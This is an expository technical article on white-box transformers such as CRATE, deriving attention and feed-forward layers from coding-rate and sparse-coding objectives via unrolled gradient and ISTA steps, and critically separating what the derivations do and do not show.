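# Transformer blocks as unrolled gradient-descent steps: what white-box transformers do and do not establish

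## Transformer blocks, gradient steps and unrolled algorithms

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input, such as a sentence or an image, as a set of vectors and refines them through a stack of similar layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Engineers found the design largely by trial and error, and training sets its millions or billions of numbers, so even someone who knows every detail of the architecture usually can't say what a given layer accomplishes.

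White-box transformers are an attempt to work in the opposite order. The designer starts with an objective, a formula that scores how good a set of vectors is, then chooses an optimisation algorithm that improves the score step by step. Each step becomes one layer of the network. The designers call such networks "white-box", but this does not mean that anyone understands every learned weight. The best-known example is CRATE, which Yaodong Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook on this approach, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues interpret residual networks, convolutional networks and transformers as optimisation algorithms that compress their data further at every layer.

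How much of that is true depends on the exact claim, which is hard to state without some background on transformer blocks and unrolled gradient descent.

### The standard block

A transformer first splits its input into $N$ tokens (words, parts of words or patches of an image) and assigns each a vector of $d$ numbers. These vectors are the columns of a $d \times N$ token matrix $Z$, and $Z^l$ is the matrix that enters layer $l$. Each layer, or block, has two stages. The formulas below follow *An Introduction to Transformers* (Turner, 2023), with small changes of notation.

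Both stages begin with LayerNorm, which rescales each token separately. It subtracts the mean of the token's $d$ entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Let $\bar Z = \mathrm{LN}(Z^l)$. The first stage is attention, which runs in $H$ parallel copies, or heads. Head $h$ multiplies the normalised tokens by three learned matrices to get queries, keys and values:

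$$Q_h = W^Q_h \bar Z, \qquad K_h = W^K_h \bar Z, \qquad V_h = W^V_h \bar Z.$$

Each of these has $N$ columns of some smaller length $p$, typically $d/H$. The head then compares every key with every query:

$$A_h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{K_h^\top Q_h}{\sqrt{p}}\right).$$

The softmax exponentiates the entries and divides each column by its sum, so column $j$ of $A_h$ holds $N$ positive weights that add up to one. They determine how much token $j$ takes from each of the others. The head forms the weighted average of the values, an output matrix $W^O_h$ maps the result back to $d$ dimensions, and the block adds the sum over heads to what it started with:

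$$Y^l = Z^l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W^O_h V_h A_h.$$

The second stage is the feed-forward part, a small network that treats every token alike and lets no information pass between them:

$$Z^{l+1} = Y^l + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(Y^l) + b_1\big) + b_2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, $\max(x, 0)$, and the block adds the vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ to every column. The bare $Z^l$ and $Y^l$ at the front of the two sums are the skip connections (also called residual connections), so each stage only has to supply a correction to the vectors it receives. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes variants that apply LayerNorm before attention, as here, and variants that apply it after.

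Training can set the four matrices of a head to any values, independently of each other. Separate query and key matrices allow asymmetric relations. In Turner's example, "caulking iron" should be strongly associated with "tool", but "tool" only weakly with "caulking iron". Turner also reports knowing of no experimental evidence in favour of keeping the two matrices separate. Derivations from an objective, however, tend to force such matrices to be equal.

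### Gradient steps

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ of a function $f$ at a point $x$ is the direction in which $f$ rises fastest, with a length equal to the slope in that direction. Gradient descent lowers $f$ by repeatedly stepping the other way:

$$x^{k+1} = x^k - h\,\nabla f(x^k).$$

The number $h > 0$ is the step size. A small enough step lowers $f$, unless the gradient is already zero, because $f$ is nearly linear close to $x$. A longer step can overshoot the minimum and increase $f$, because the gradient only describes $f$ near $x$. Suppose $f(x) = 5x^2$ and the starting point is $x = 1$, where $f = 5$ and the gradient is 10. A step size of 0.05 leads to $x = 0.5$, where $f = 1.25$, and a step size of 0.1 lands exactly on the minimum. A step size of 0.25 leads to $x = -1.5$, where $f = 11.25$, and each further step of that size increases $f$ again.

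How long a step is safe depends on how sharply the function curves. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Then, as Buchanan and colleagues show, $f$ lies everywhere below a bowl that touches it at the current point:

$$f(x') \le f(x) + \langle \nabla f(x),\, x' - x\rangle + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert x' - x\rVert^2.$$

The bottom of the bowl is at $x - \frac{1}{\beta}\nabla f(x)$, so a step of size $1/\beta$ cannot raise $f$. In the example, $\beta = 10$, so this is the step size of 0.1 that landed on the minimum. If the step size is learned, as it often is in the networks discussed here, nothing automatically keeps it in the safe range.

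A white-box transformer involves two optimisations with different objectives. When gradient descent trains the network, $x$ stands for the weights, and the steps happen once, before anyone uses the model. In the optimisation that the layers carry out, $x$ is the token matrix, and the steps happen anew for every input while the weights stay fixed. A white-box transformer that classifies images still gets its weights in the ordinary way, from a loss on its classifications.

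### Two-part objectives and the proximal step

Many useful objectives are the sum of a data term, which asks that the answer fit the observations, and a regulariser, which asks that the answer be simple in some sense. The standard example, and the ancestor of the networks in question, is sparse coding. Given a vector $x$ and a matrix $D$ whose columns are building blocks (the dictionary), find a code $z$ that rebuilds $x$ from only a few of them:

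$$E(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, and it pushes small entries to exactly zero.

That second term has a kink at zero, where it has no gradient. The way round this is a proximal step. Instead of following a slope, it looks for a point that has a small penalty and is still close to the current point $u$:

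$$\mathrm{prox}(u) = \arg\min_v \left\{ \frac{1}{2h}\lVert v - u\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert v\rVert_1 \right\}.$$

This second minimisation has a one-line solution, soft-thresholding, which moves every entry towards zero by $h\lambda$ and sets it to zero if it would cross. With a threshold of 0.5, an entry of 2 becomes 1.5 and an entry of 0.3 becomes 0. If the code's entries must be non-negative, the formula simplifies to $\max(u_i - h\lambda, 0)$, which is the ReLU with a constant subtracted first. One of the most common components of neural networks therefore appears in the solution of a penalised problem, and this sort of coincidence tends to appeal to people who like the white-box programme.

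A gradient step on the data term followed by soft-thresholding is one iteration of ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm:

$$z^{k+1} = \mathrm{shrink}_{h\lambda}\big(z^k - h\,D^\top(Dz^k - x)\big).$$

With a small enough step size, ISTA never raises $E$ and converges to the minimum. This guarantee applies to the sum of the two terms after a full iteration. The gradient step alone may raise the penalty, and the shrinking step alone may raise the reconstruction error.

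If the dictionary $D$ is unknown too, the problem becomes much harder, because $E$ is no longer convex (bowl-shaped) in $D$ and the codes $z$ together. It is still convex in either one with the other fixed, so alternating minimisation improves the codes for the current dictionary, then the dictionary for the current codes, and repeats. The columns of $D$ need a cap on their length, because otherwise the algorithm can shrink the penalty by scaling the codes down and the dictionary up, which leaves $Dz$ unchanged. Each step works on the whole of $E$, so it cannot raise $E$ if it minimises properly. CRATE also alternates between two kinds of step, but each works on only part of its objective, and a step that lowers one part can make another worse.

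### Unrolling

ISTA can need a great many iterations, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants codes in real time. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, found a way to cut the number down. Multiply out the ISTA formula and it becomes

$$z^{k+1} = \mathrm{shrink}_{\theta}\big(W_e\,x + G\,z^k\big), \qquad W_e = hD^\top,\quad G = I - hD^\top D,\quad \theta = h\lambda.$$

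Each iteration consists of a matrix multiplication, an addition and a simple nonlinearity, like a layer of a neural network. A fixed number $T$ of iterations in sequence therefore forms a network with $T$ layers. Instead of computing $W_e$, $G$ and $\theta$ from their formulas, Gregor and LeCun learned all three by backpropagation, the usual method of tracing an output error back to the weights that caused it. They trained the network to reproduce optimal codes that a slower algorithm had computed in advance, and named it LISTA, for learned ISTA.

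They tested LISTA against FISTA, a faster variant of ISTA, on 10-by-10-pixel patches of photographs, using codes of 100 and of 400 entries. After one iteration, the squared distance from the optimal code was 1.50 for LISTA and 21 for FISTA with 100 entries, and 2.45 and 22 with 400 entries. FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one LISTA iteration with 100 entries, and 35 with 400.

The speed comes from specialising in one kind of input. The drawback is that Gregor and LeCun give no guarantee that the network reaches the true optimum when run for more steps than it was trained for. They built a second network from coordinate descent, an algorithm that changes one entry of the code at a time. When its matrices started from random values, this network did worse than the original algorithm at high iteration counts.

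Unrolling is the general name for this construction, in which each iteration becomes a layer and the algorithm's parameters become the network's weights. The review *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019) lists image deblurring, medical imaging and speech separation among the uses of unrolling. The algorithm determines the order of the operations, the nonlinearity, and which quantity each matrix multiplies, while the designer chooses the number of layers. Backpropagation sets the matrices, the thresholds and often the step sizes, and many later networks have a separate set for each layer.

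This freedom improves performance but loosens the tie to the algorithm. In ISTA, both $W_e$ and $G$ come from one dictionary. Once training can set them independently, there may be no dictionary, and so no objective of the original form, for which the layer is an ISTA step. Monga and colleagues mention theoretical work in which the best weights for LISTA recover a coupling of this kind in the limit of many layers, so training may preserve the link, but it doesn't have to. LISTA's training also scored only the final code and did not reward the intermediate layers for lowering $E$.

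### Why the likeness proves nothing

Put a transformer stage next to a gradient step:

$$Z^{l+1} = Z^l + U(Z^l), \qquad\qquad Z^{l+1} = Z^l - h\,\nabla f(Z^l).$$

People noticed this resemblance in residual networks before anyone extended the comparison to transformers. But any map from token matrices to token matrices fits the form on the left. If a layer computes $F(Z)$, we can set $U(Z) = F(Z) - Z$. A skip connection makes small corrections easy to learn, but it does not make them descent steps on any objective.

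For $U$ to be a gradient (on the whole space, with the usual smoothness), its Jacobian must be symmetric, which means that nudging entry $i$ of the input must affect entry $j$ of the update exactly as much as nudging entry $j$ affects entry $i$. Most updates fail this condition. One example is the field that moves the point $(a, b)$ in the direction $(-b, a)$, which carries points in circles around the origin. If this field were the negative gradient of some function, the function would decrease all the way round each circle, but it must have the same value when the point returns to its start.

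Attention is a gradient step only with special weights. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) derives a constraint that links the query-key weights to the value-output weights. *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) assumes that each head's score matrix, the product of its key and query matrices, is symmetric and equal to its value matrix. This does not hold for transformers in general, and ordinary training imposes neither condition. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) gives weights for which the motion in a simplified, continuous-time model of single-head attention is not the gradient flow of any energy function, however distance is measured.

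Even so, trained transformers may still descend a function, because a step can lower a function without following its gradient exactly. Any direction less than 90 degrees from straight downhill works if the step is short enough. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (2026) suggests reading the feed-forward part this way when its weights lack the symmetry that would make it a true gradient. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) gives some reason to expect descent of the training loss. It argues, from a first-order approximation, that training pushes each residual block to move its input within 90 degrees of the direction that lowers this loss. The argument applies only to the loss on the task, so it does not support the claim that transformers descend a compression objective or any other function a theorist might propose.

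### Three claims

Discussions of this subject often slide between three statements, and they need different evidence.

- (a) Derivation: someone can derive the block from an objective over the activations (the token matrix), with stated approximations.
- (b) Descent: in the trained network, that same objective falls from each layer to the next on real inputs.
- (c) Optimiser: the trained model is itself an optimiser. In one version it runs something like gradient descent on a loss over examples in its prompt. In the other it is a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that searches for options that score well on a goal it represents internally.

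Claim (a) can be checked mathematically before a network exists, but claim (b) does not follow from it and has to be measured. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, observe that trained unrolled transformers do not descend steadily from layer to layer, and they offer two reasons. First, the learned weights may not satisfy the conditions under which the derivation guarantees descent. Second, training creates a two-level problem, in which the forward pass is meant to lower an energy that depends on the weights, while training changes those weights, and therefore the energy, to reduce a different loss.

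Claim (c) is even further removed. A function can decrease steadily through a network that doesn't represent it, just as a marble rolling into a bowl loses potential energy without representing that energy. Conversely, a standard transformer that wasn't derived from any objective might fit a regression to the examples in its prompt while every compression objective in the literature increases.

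## From the coding-rate objective to an attention step

Claim (a) rests on about a page of algebra for CRATE's attention step. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan et al., 2023) defines a score for token matrices based on the theory of data compression, takes the gradient of one part of the score, and simplifies that gradient until it has the form of attention.

### The coding rate

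Suppose someone wants to store the $N$ tokens of an input approximately, with an average error of at most $\epsilon$. If the tokens all lie along one line, one number per token will do. If they spread out in every direction, each token needs $d$ numbers. The coding rate estimates the average cost per token:

$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\Big(I + \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}\,Z^\top Z\Big).$$

The entries of $Z^\top Z$ are the inner products of all pairs of tokens. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The formula is easier to read in terms of the singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$ of $Z$, which measure how far the tokens extend along a set of perpendicular directions:

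$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}\,s_i^2\Big).$$

Each direction adds its own term to the coding rate. Because the term is logarithmic, stretching the tokens further along a direction they already fill adds less than spreading them into a new one. In the geometric picture from *ReduNet* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), balls of radius $\epsilon$ fill the region that the vectors span, and the logarithm of the number of balls is the number of bits needed to record which ball a vector is in.

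As a small example, two tokens of length 1 in the plane with $\epsilon = 1$ give $d = N = 2$, so the factor in front of $Z^\top Z$ is 1. If the tokens are identical, $Z^\top Z$ is a matrix of ones, the determinant is 3, and $R = \tfrac12 \ln 3 \approx 0.55$. If they are at right angles, $Z^\top Z$ is the identity, the determinant is 4, and $R = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

It seems safest to read $R$ as a score that rises as the tokens spread over more directions, because its values are not literal storage sizes. The formula treats the tokens as independent draws from a single Gaussian distribution centred on zero, which the words of a sentence are not. It also assumes many tokens. The underlying estimate of the total length has a factor of $N + d$, which $R$ replaces with $N$, but in a transformer $N$ is often smaller than $d$. *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion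 Function* (2025) treats the log-determinant as an approximation to the exact minimum even for a true Gaussian, and proposes an alternative with a parameter that adapts to the data at each iteration.

### Maximal coding rate reduction and ReduNet

A network that only maximised $R$ would scatter its vectors as widely as it could, whether or not they had anything in common. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, therefore subtracted a second coding rate. The columns of their $Z$ were feature vectors of whole data points, such as images, and each had a class label. If $Z_j$ holds the $N_j$ columns of class $j$, their objective, which they named maximal coding rate reduction, is

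$$\max_Z \; R(Z) - \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,R(Z_j).$$

The first term favors spreading out the data set as a whole, and the second favors classes that each take few bits to encode on their own. Chan and colleagues prove that at the optimum the classes occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, provided the space has enough dimensions. If the coding precision is high enough, each class also fills its subspace. Ordinary classification training tends instead to shrink each class towards a single point, an effect known as neural collapse.

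Longer vectors always increase this difference, so the comparison only makes sense for vectors of a fixed scale. Yu and colleagues suggest putting every feature vector on the unit sphere, which they see as a justification for the normalisation layers that engineers had already found useful.

The 2020 paper used the objective as a training loss for a conventional network. ReduNet turned it into the network itself. Each layer takes one step of gradient ascent on the objective and rescales the result to length 1:

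$$z^{l+1} \propto z^l + \eta\Big(E\,z^l - \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,\hat\pi_j\,C_j\,z^l\Big), \qquad E = \alpha\,(I + \alpha ZZ^\top)^{-1}, \quad \alpha = \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}.$$

The matrix $C_j$ has the same form as $E$ but uses only the vectors of class $j$. Multiplying by $E$ keeps the directions in which the whole data set varies little and shrinks the rest, so adding $Ez$ pushes the data outwards. Subtracting $C_j z$ removes the part of $z$ that the other vectors in its class approximate poorly. A new image has no label, so the network estimates its class membership $\hat\pi_j$ with a softmax over the classes, which gives the most weight to the class with the smallest $\lVert C_j z\rVert$.

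All these matrices come directly from the training data. The builder computes those of the first layer, passes the training data through it, computes those of the second layer from the result, and carries on to the end. This needs no backpropagation, although Chan and colleagues add that backpropagation can fine-tune the finished network. Buchanan and colleagues illustrate the method with 1,500 points in three clusters on a sphere and a ReduNet of 2,000 layers. The clusters contracted and ended up at roughly right angles to one another, and new points from the same distributions went to the right clusters. (A couple of hundred layers would have been enough, they say.)

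In a longer version of the CRATE paper, subtitled *Compression Is All There Is?*, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could verify ReduNet only on small data sets and that direct implementations had not been competitive at scale. They attribute this to the difficulty of computing the gradient, which requires inverting large matrices.

### Subspaces in place of labels

CRATE keeps the idea of subtracting one coding rate from another, but applies it to different objects. The columns of $Z$ are now the tokens of a single input, and nobody has labelled them. In place of classes there are $K$ subspaces of dimension $p$, one for each attention head. A $d \times p$ matrix $U_k$ with orthonormal columns describes the $k$-th subspace, and $P_k = U_k^\top Z$ holds the coordinates of all the tokens within it. The compression term adds up the coding rates of these projections:

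$$R^c(Z) = \sum_{k=1}^K R(P_k) = \tfrac12 \sum_{k=1}^K \log\det\big(I + \gamma\,P_k^\top P_k\big), \qquad \gamma = \frac{p}{N\epsilon^2}.$$

Unlike a data point, which belongs to one class, a token can have components in several subspaces at once. The longer paper describes $R^c$ as an upper bound on the number of bits needed to store the tokens, because their true joint distribution, and hence their true coding rate, is unknown. Backpropagation from the task loss sets the $U_k$ separately for each layer, so each layer has its own $R^c$.

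In the small example, let the two subspaces be the two coordinate axes, so that $p = 1$ and $\gamma = \tfrac12$. If both tokens lie on the first axis, the determinant for the first projection is 2 and the second projection contributes nothing, so $R^c = \tfrac12\ln 2 \approx 0.35$. If one token lies on each axis, the determinant for each projection is 1.5, so $R^c = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The difference $R - R^c$ is therefore about 0.20 for the identical tokens and 0.29 for the orthogonal ones. Spreading the tokens out slightly worsens $R^c$ but improves $R$ by more.

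The full CRATE objective, sparse rate reduction, adds a penalty on the number of nonzero entries:

$$\max \;\; R(Z) - R^c(Z) - \lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0.$$

In practice, the sum of absolute values, $\lVert Z\rVert_1$, usually replaces the count of nonzero entries, as in sparse coding. The first term favors variety among the tokens, which helps prevent them from all becoming the same. The second favors tokens that take up little space within the learned subspaces, and the third favors vectors with few nonzero coordinates. Reversing the objective's sign gives an energy function that a forward pass is supposed to lower.

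Yu and colleagues justify the third term by pointing out that the first two stay the same if the tokens and the subspaces rotate together, so those two terms do not align the vectors with the coordinate axes. The third term also helps distinguish some token arrangements that the first two score equally, as the small example shows. Both coding rates depend on the tokens only through the matrix $ZZ^\top$. If the two orthogonal tokens rotate by 45 degrees while the subspaces stay fixed, $ZZ^\top$ is still the identity and $R - R^c$ is still 0.29, even though neither token lies in either subspace any more. The number of nonzero entries, however, rises from two to four.

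Results about the labelled objective may not hold for the objective with fixed subspaces, either. Longer vectors always score higher with labels, but with fixed subspaces, two identical tokens halfway between the axes score about 0.14 at length 1 and exactly 0 at length 2.

### The gradient and its approximations

Yu and colleagues split the objective in two. The first half of each layer lowers $R^c$, and the second half, the ISTA step, deals with the other two terms. For the first half they start from the exact gradient:

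$$\nabla R^c(Z) = \gamma\sum_{k=1}^K U_k\,P_k\,\big(I + \gamma P_k^\top P_k\big)^{-1}.$$

With a single token and a single dimension, $R^c$ is $\tfrac12\log(1 + \gamma x^2)$, and its slope is $\gamma x/(1 + \gamma x^2)$. The general gradient formula has the same form, with a matrix inverse in place of the division and $U_k$ in front to map the result back to $d$ dimensions.

The inverse has a statistical meaning, which Chan and colleagues worked out for ReduNet. Let $p_i$ be the $i$-th column of $P_k$, the part of token $i$ that lies in subspace $k$. Ridge regression predicts $p_i$ as a weighted sum of the columns of $P_k$, with a penalty on large weights:

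$$q_i = \arg\min_q \Big\{\lVert p_i - P_k\,q\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\lVert q\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

The $i$-th column of $P_k(I + \gamma P_k^\top P_k)^{-1}$ is the residual $p_i - P_k q_i$, the part of $p_i$ the regression fails to predict. A gradient descent step subtracts a fraction of this residual, which moves each token towards its prediction. Yu and colleagues write that the regression predicts each token from the other tokens, but token $i$ is also among its own predictors in the algebra, and only the penalty on $q_i$ prevents it from predicting itself perfectly.

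In the small example, the residual of each of the two identical tokens is half the token. For each orthogonal token, the residual is two thirds of the token, since neither token helps predict the other. In both cases the step only shortens the tokens, and it shortens them less if they resemble each other.

Every head needs the inverse of an $N \times N$ matrix, in every layer and for every input, which is far too expensive. The first approximation replaces the inverse with the beginning of its Neumann series, the matrix version of $1/(1+x) = 1 - x + x^2 - \dots$, which works well if $\gamma P_k^\top P_k$ is small:

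$$\nabla R^c(Z) \approx \gamma\sum_k U_k P_k\big(I - \gamma P_k^\top P_k\big) = \gamma\Big(\sum_k U_kU_k^\top\Big)Z \;-\; \gamma^2\sum_k U_k P_k\big(P_k^\top P_k\big).$$

The last term is already a simple form of attention. The matrix $P_k^\top P_k$ contains a similarity score for every pair of tokens in the subspace, and multiplying $P_k$ by it sums the tokens, weighted by those scores.

Next, Yu and colleagues replace the scores with their softmax, taken column by column:

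$$P_k^\top P_k \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{softmax}\big(P_k^\top P_k\big).$$

Yu and colleagues introduce the softmax because the tokens of one input may come from different subspaces, and each token's update should use only tokens from its own group. They interpret the softmax weights as a distribution of membership. The softmax is a modelling choice, not a further term of a series. The exact gradient multiplies every token by the same $d \times d$ matrix, whereas after the softmax each token has its own weighted average. In the orthogonal example, the first head's scores for the token on the second axis are both zero, and the softmax turns them into weights of one half each.

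The remaining approximation concerns the first term, where Yu and colleagues assume that the projections onto the subspaces add up to the identity:

$$\sum_k U_kU_k^\top \approx I.$$

This holds exactly if the subspaces are mutually orthogonal and together span the whole space. Near-orthogonality is enough for the derivation if every token lies close to one of the subspaces, because projecting a token onto that subspace then leaves it almost unchanged, and projecting it onto the others gives almost zero.

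With a step size of $\kappa$, the pieces combine into

$$Z - \kappa\nabla R^c(Z) \;\approx\; (1 - \kappa\gamma)\,Z + \kappa\gamma\,\mathrm{MSSA}(Z), \qquad \mathrm{MSSA}(Z) = \gamma\sum_{k=1}^K U_k\,P_k\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(P_k^\top P_k\big).$$

MSSA stands for multi-head subspace self-attention. The first term on the right is a slightly scaled-down skip connection, which comes from the current point in gradient descent and the leading term of the series. Yu and colleagues describe their approximations as the simplest available and do not claim that the resulting network is optimal. They expect more careful approximations to give different and perhaps better operators.

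### A second route, through denoising

The same paper reaches an attention-like formula from another direction, by asking how best to remove noise from a vector. Suppose an observed token is $x = z + \sigma w$, where $z$ is the clean token and $w$ is standard Gaussian noise. Tweedie's formula gives the estimate of $z$ with the smallest mean squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] = x + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log q(x),$$

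where $q$ is the probability density of the noisy tokens. The best estimate is thus one gradient step uphill, towards places where noisy tokens are more common, with a step size equal to the variance of the noise. The formula holds for any distribution of $z$, but it's only useful to someone who knows $q$.

Yu and colleagues assume that $z$ comes from a mixture of $K$ Gaussians, all centred on zero. The $k$-th has probability $\pi_k$ and a covariance matrix $C_k$, and it lies entirely within the subspace that $U_k$ describes. (These $C_k$ are not ReduNet's class matrices.) For this mixture the formula becomes

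$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] = x - \sum_k w_k(x)\;\sigma^2\,(C_k + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}x,$$

where $w_k(x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from the $k$-th Gaussian. So far everything is exact. Two assumptions simplify it. One is that $\pi_k\det(C_k + \sigma^2 I)^{-1/2}$ is the same for every $k$, which holds, for instance, if the Gaussians are equally likely and have the same shape. Then $w_k$ depends only on how well $x$ fits each subspace. The other is that the noise is small compared with the spread of the data inside the subspaces, so that $\sigma^2(C_k + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$ is close to $I - U_kU_k^\top$, the projection that removes everything inside subspace $k$. The result is

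$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] \approx \sum_k w_k\,U_kU_k^\top x, \qquad w = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\begin{bmatrix}\lVert U_1^\top x\rVert^2\\ \vdots\\ \lVert U_K^\top x\rVert^2\end{bmatrix}\right).$$

The denoiser projects the token onto every subspace and averages the projections, giving most of the weight to the subspace that captures most of the token. With the two axes as subspaces, $\sigma = 0.3$ and an observed token $(1, 0.3)$, the weights are about 0.994 and 0.006. The estimate is about $(0.994, 0.002)$, so the denoiser has removed almost all of the component along the second axis.

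The denoiser has some of the parts of attention: one matrix per head for reading and writing, a softmax, and a sum over heads. But its derivation concerns a single token, and its softmax runs over the heads, whereas the softmax in MSSA and ordinary attention runs over the tokens within each head. Yu and colleagues set $N = 1$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$ in the attention step and find that it matches the denoiser apart from what they call "one minor difference", which is that MSSA sums its heads without weighting them.

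That difference seems to matter. With one token, the softmax over tokens has a single entry, which is always 1, so the attention step becomes $\sum_k U_kU_k^\top x$. If the projections add up to the identity, as the first derivation assumes, this is just $x$. In the example, the token $(1, 0.3)$ comes out unchanged and keeps its noise. The weights over heads do all the denoising, and MSSA doesn't have them. Yu and colleagues mention weighting the heads this way as a possible variant but leave it for later work.

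The longer paper offers a better link between compression and denoising, because it covers many tokens at once. It assumes that the tokens come from the same kind of mixture, with vanishingly small noise and with each token's subspace drawn independently and uniformly at random. It also assumes that the numbers of tokens, dimensions and subspaces are in proportions typical of real transformers. According to the informal statement of its theorem, the negative gradient of $R^c$ at each token then points towards the nearest subspace. The theorem covers the exact gradient, not the softmax that replaces part of it in MSSA. Unlike the denoiser, the exact gradient can't choose a subspace for each token by comparing the candidates, because it multiplies every token by the same matrix.

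So neither route by itself derives a softmax over tokens from its starting objective. The softmax in the denoising formula follows from the rules of probability, given the assumptions, but it weights subspaces for a single token. The compression route does use a softmax over tokens, but its designers added it by hand.

### MSSA beside standard attention

The operator that comes out of the compression route is nonetheless very close in form to a standard attention layer:

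| | Standard attention | MSSA as derived |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | Three independent matrices $W^Q_h, W^K_h, W^V_h$ | One matrix, $U_k^\top$, for all three |
| Scores | $K_h^\top Q_h/\sqrt{p}$ | $P_k^\top P_k$, with no $\sqrt{p}$ |
| Softmax | Over tokens, within each head | Over tokens, within each head |
| Return to $d$ dimensions | A fourth matrix, $W^O_h$ | $U_k$ again, times $\gamma$ |
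| Skip connection | $Z$ plus the output | $(1-\kappa\gamma)Z$ plus $\kappa\gamma$ times the output |

The tied weights matter most. An MSSA head uses one matrix where a standard head uses four of the same size, so at equal dimensions MSSA needs a quarter of the attention parameters. Tying the weights also makes the scores symmetric before the softmax, so token $i$ has the same score for token $j$ as $j$ has for $i$. A one-sided association like Turner's "caulking iron" and "tool" can then arise only from the way the softmax normalises each column. A token's score for itself is its squared length within the subspace, so no other token of the same length there can have a higher score for it.

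Tying where a head writes to where it reads is just as restrictive. A standard head can read information along one direction of the token space and write it along a different one, or reverse its sign. An MSSA head averages the tokens' components in one subspace and writes the result back into the same subspace. It can pull similar tokens together, as compression requires, but it can't convert one kind of feature into another.

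Yu and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton had suggested setting the query, key and value matrices equal, and say their derivation confirms this mathematically. The derivation shows that this particular objective leads to equal matrices, but only experiments can determine whether equal matrices make a network better.

Their own implementation replaces the factor $\gamma\,[U_1, \dots, U_K]$, which maps the heads' outputs back to $d$ dimensions, with an independent learned matrix $W$. The longer paper reports that this makes training much faster. Queries, keys and values still share one matrix per head, but each head's output directions are now learned separately. This raises the attention parameter count from a quarter to half of the standard.

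## The sparse-coding step and the layer as it is built

The second half of a CRATE layer takes the output of the attention step, $Y$, and turns to the two terms that remain:

$$\min_Z \; \lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0 - R(Z).$$

The gradient of $R$, like that of $R^c$, contains the inverse of an $N \times N$ matrix. Yu and colleagues rearrange the problem so that $R$ no longer appears in it, instead of approximating the inverse as they did for $R^c$.

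### From the coding rate to sparse coding

Let $D$ be a $d \times d$ dictionary whose columns are nearly orthonormal, so that $D^\top D \approx I$, and look for a sparser matrix $Z$ that satisfies $Y = DZ$. The coding rate depends only on the inner products between tokens, and $D$ barely changes those, so $R(Z) \approx R(DZ) = R(Y)$. Every candidate then has about the same coding rate as $Y$, and only the sparsity is left to improve:

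$$\min_Z \lVert Z\rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Y = DZ.$$

Taken literally, this problem leaves nothing to choose. A square dictionary with nearly orthonormal columns is invertible, so exactly one $Z$ satisfies the constraint, and whether it is sparse depends entirely on $D$. A choice appears only in the next step, where Yu and colleagues allow some reconstruction error, replace the count of nonzero entries with the sum of absolute values, and forbid negative entries:

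$$\min_{Z \ge 0} \; \tfrac12\lVert Y - DZ\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert Z\rVert_1.$$

This is the sparse coding problem that LISTA was built for, with a sign constraint that makes it what statisticians call the non-negative LASSO. Yu and colleagues justify the constraint by reading each entry of $Z$ as how much a token uses a given column of the dictionary, so a negative entry would be hard to interpret. They also cite earlier work, mostly on classification, in which the constraint helped.

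One ISTA iteration that starts from $Z = Y$ gives the second half of the layer:

$$Z^{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(Y + \eta D^\top(Y - DY) - \eta\lambda\big).$$

For a single token $Y = (0.9, 0.1)$ with $D = I$ and $\eta\lambda = 0.2$, the dictionary reproduces the token exactly, so the middle term vanishes. Subtracting the threshold gives $(0.7, -0.1)$, and the ReLU turns this into $(0.7, 0)$. This removes the small entry but also shortens the token, which lowers the coding rate. With $\epsilon = 1$, the rate drops from 0.49 to 0.34, although the derivation treated it as constant and the original objective rewards a higher rate.

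If $D$ is orthogonal, the expression inside the ReLU becomes $(1-\eta)Y + \eta D^\top Y - \eta\lambda$. A single step of size 1 then solves the LASSO, giving $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top Y - \lambda)$. A smaller step mixes this answer with the starting point. So the skip connection in this half of the layer exists because the iteration starts from $Y$, using each token as a first guess at its own code. That guess is good only if $D$ is close to the identity.

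In form the step resembles an ordinary feed-forward part. It treats every token separately and combines matrix multiplications with a ReLU. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, a 2023 paper from the same group, notes one difference, which is that the skip connection has moved. In a standard block the ReLU sits inside the correction, and the block adds the original vector afterwards. Here the ReLU comes last and cuts off the negative entries of the whole sum. The step is also much smaller. A standard feed-forward part usually has a hidden layer four times as wide as the tokens and therefore $8d^2$ weights, against $d^2$ for the dictionary. (The later CRATE-α, from *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024), has an overcomplete dictionary, with more columns than dimensions.)

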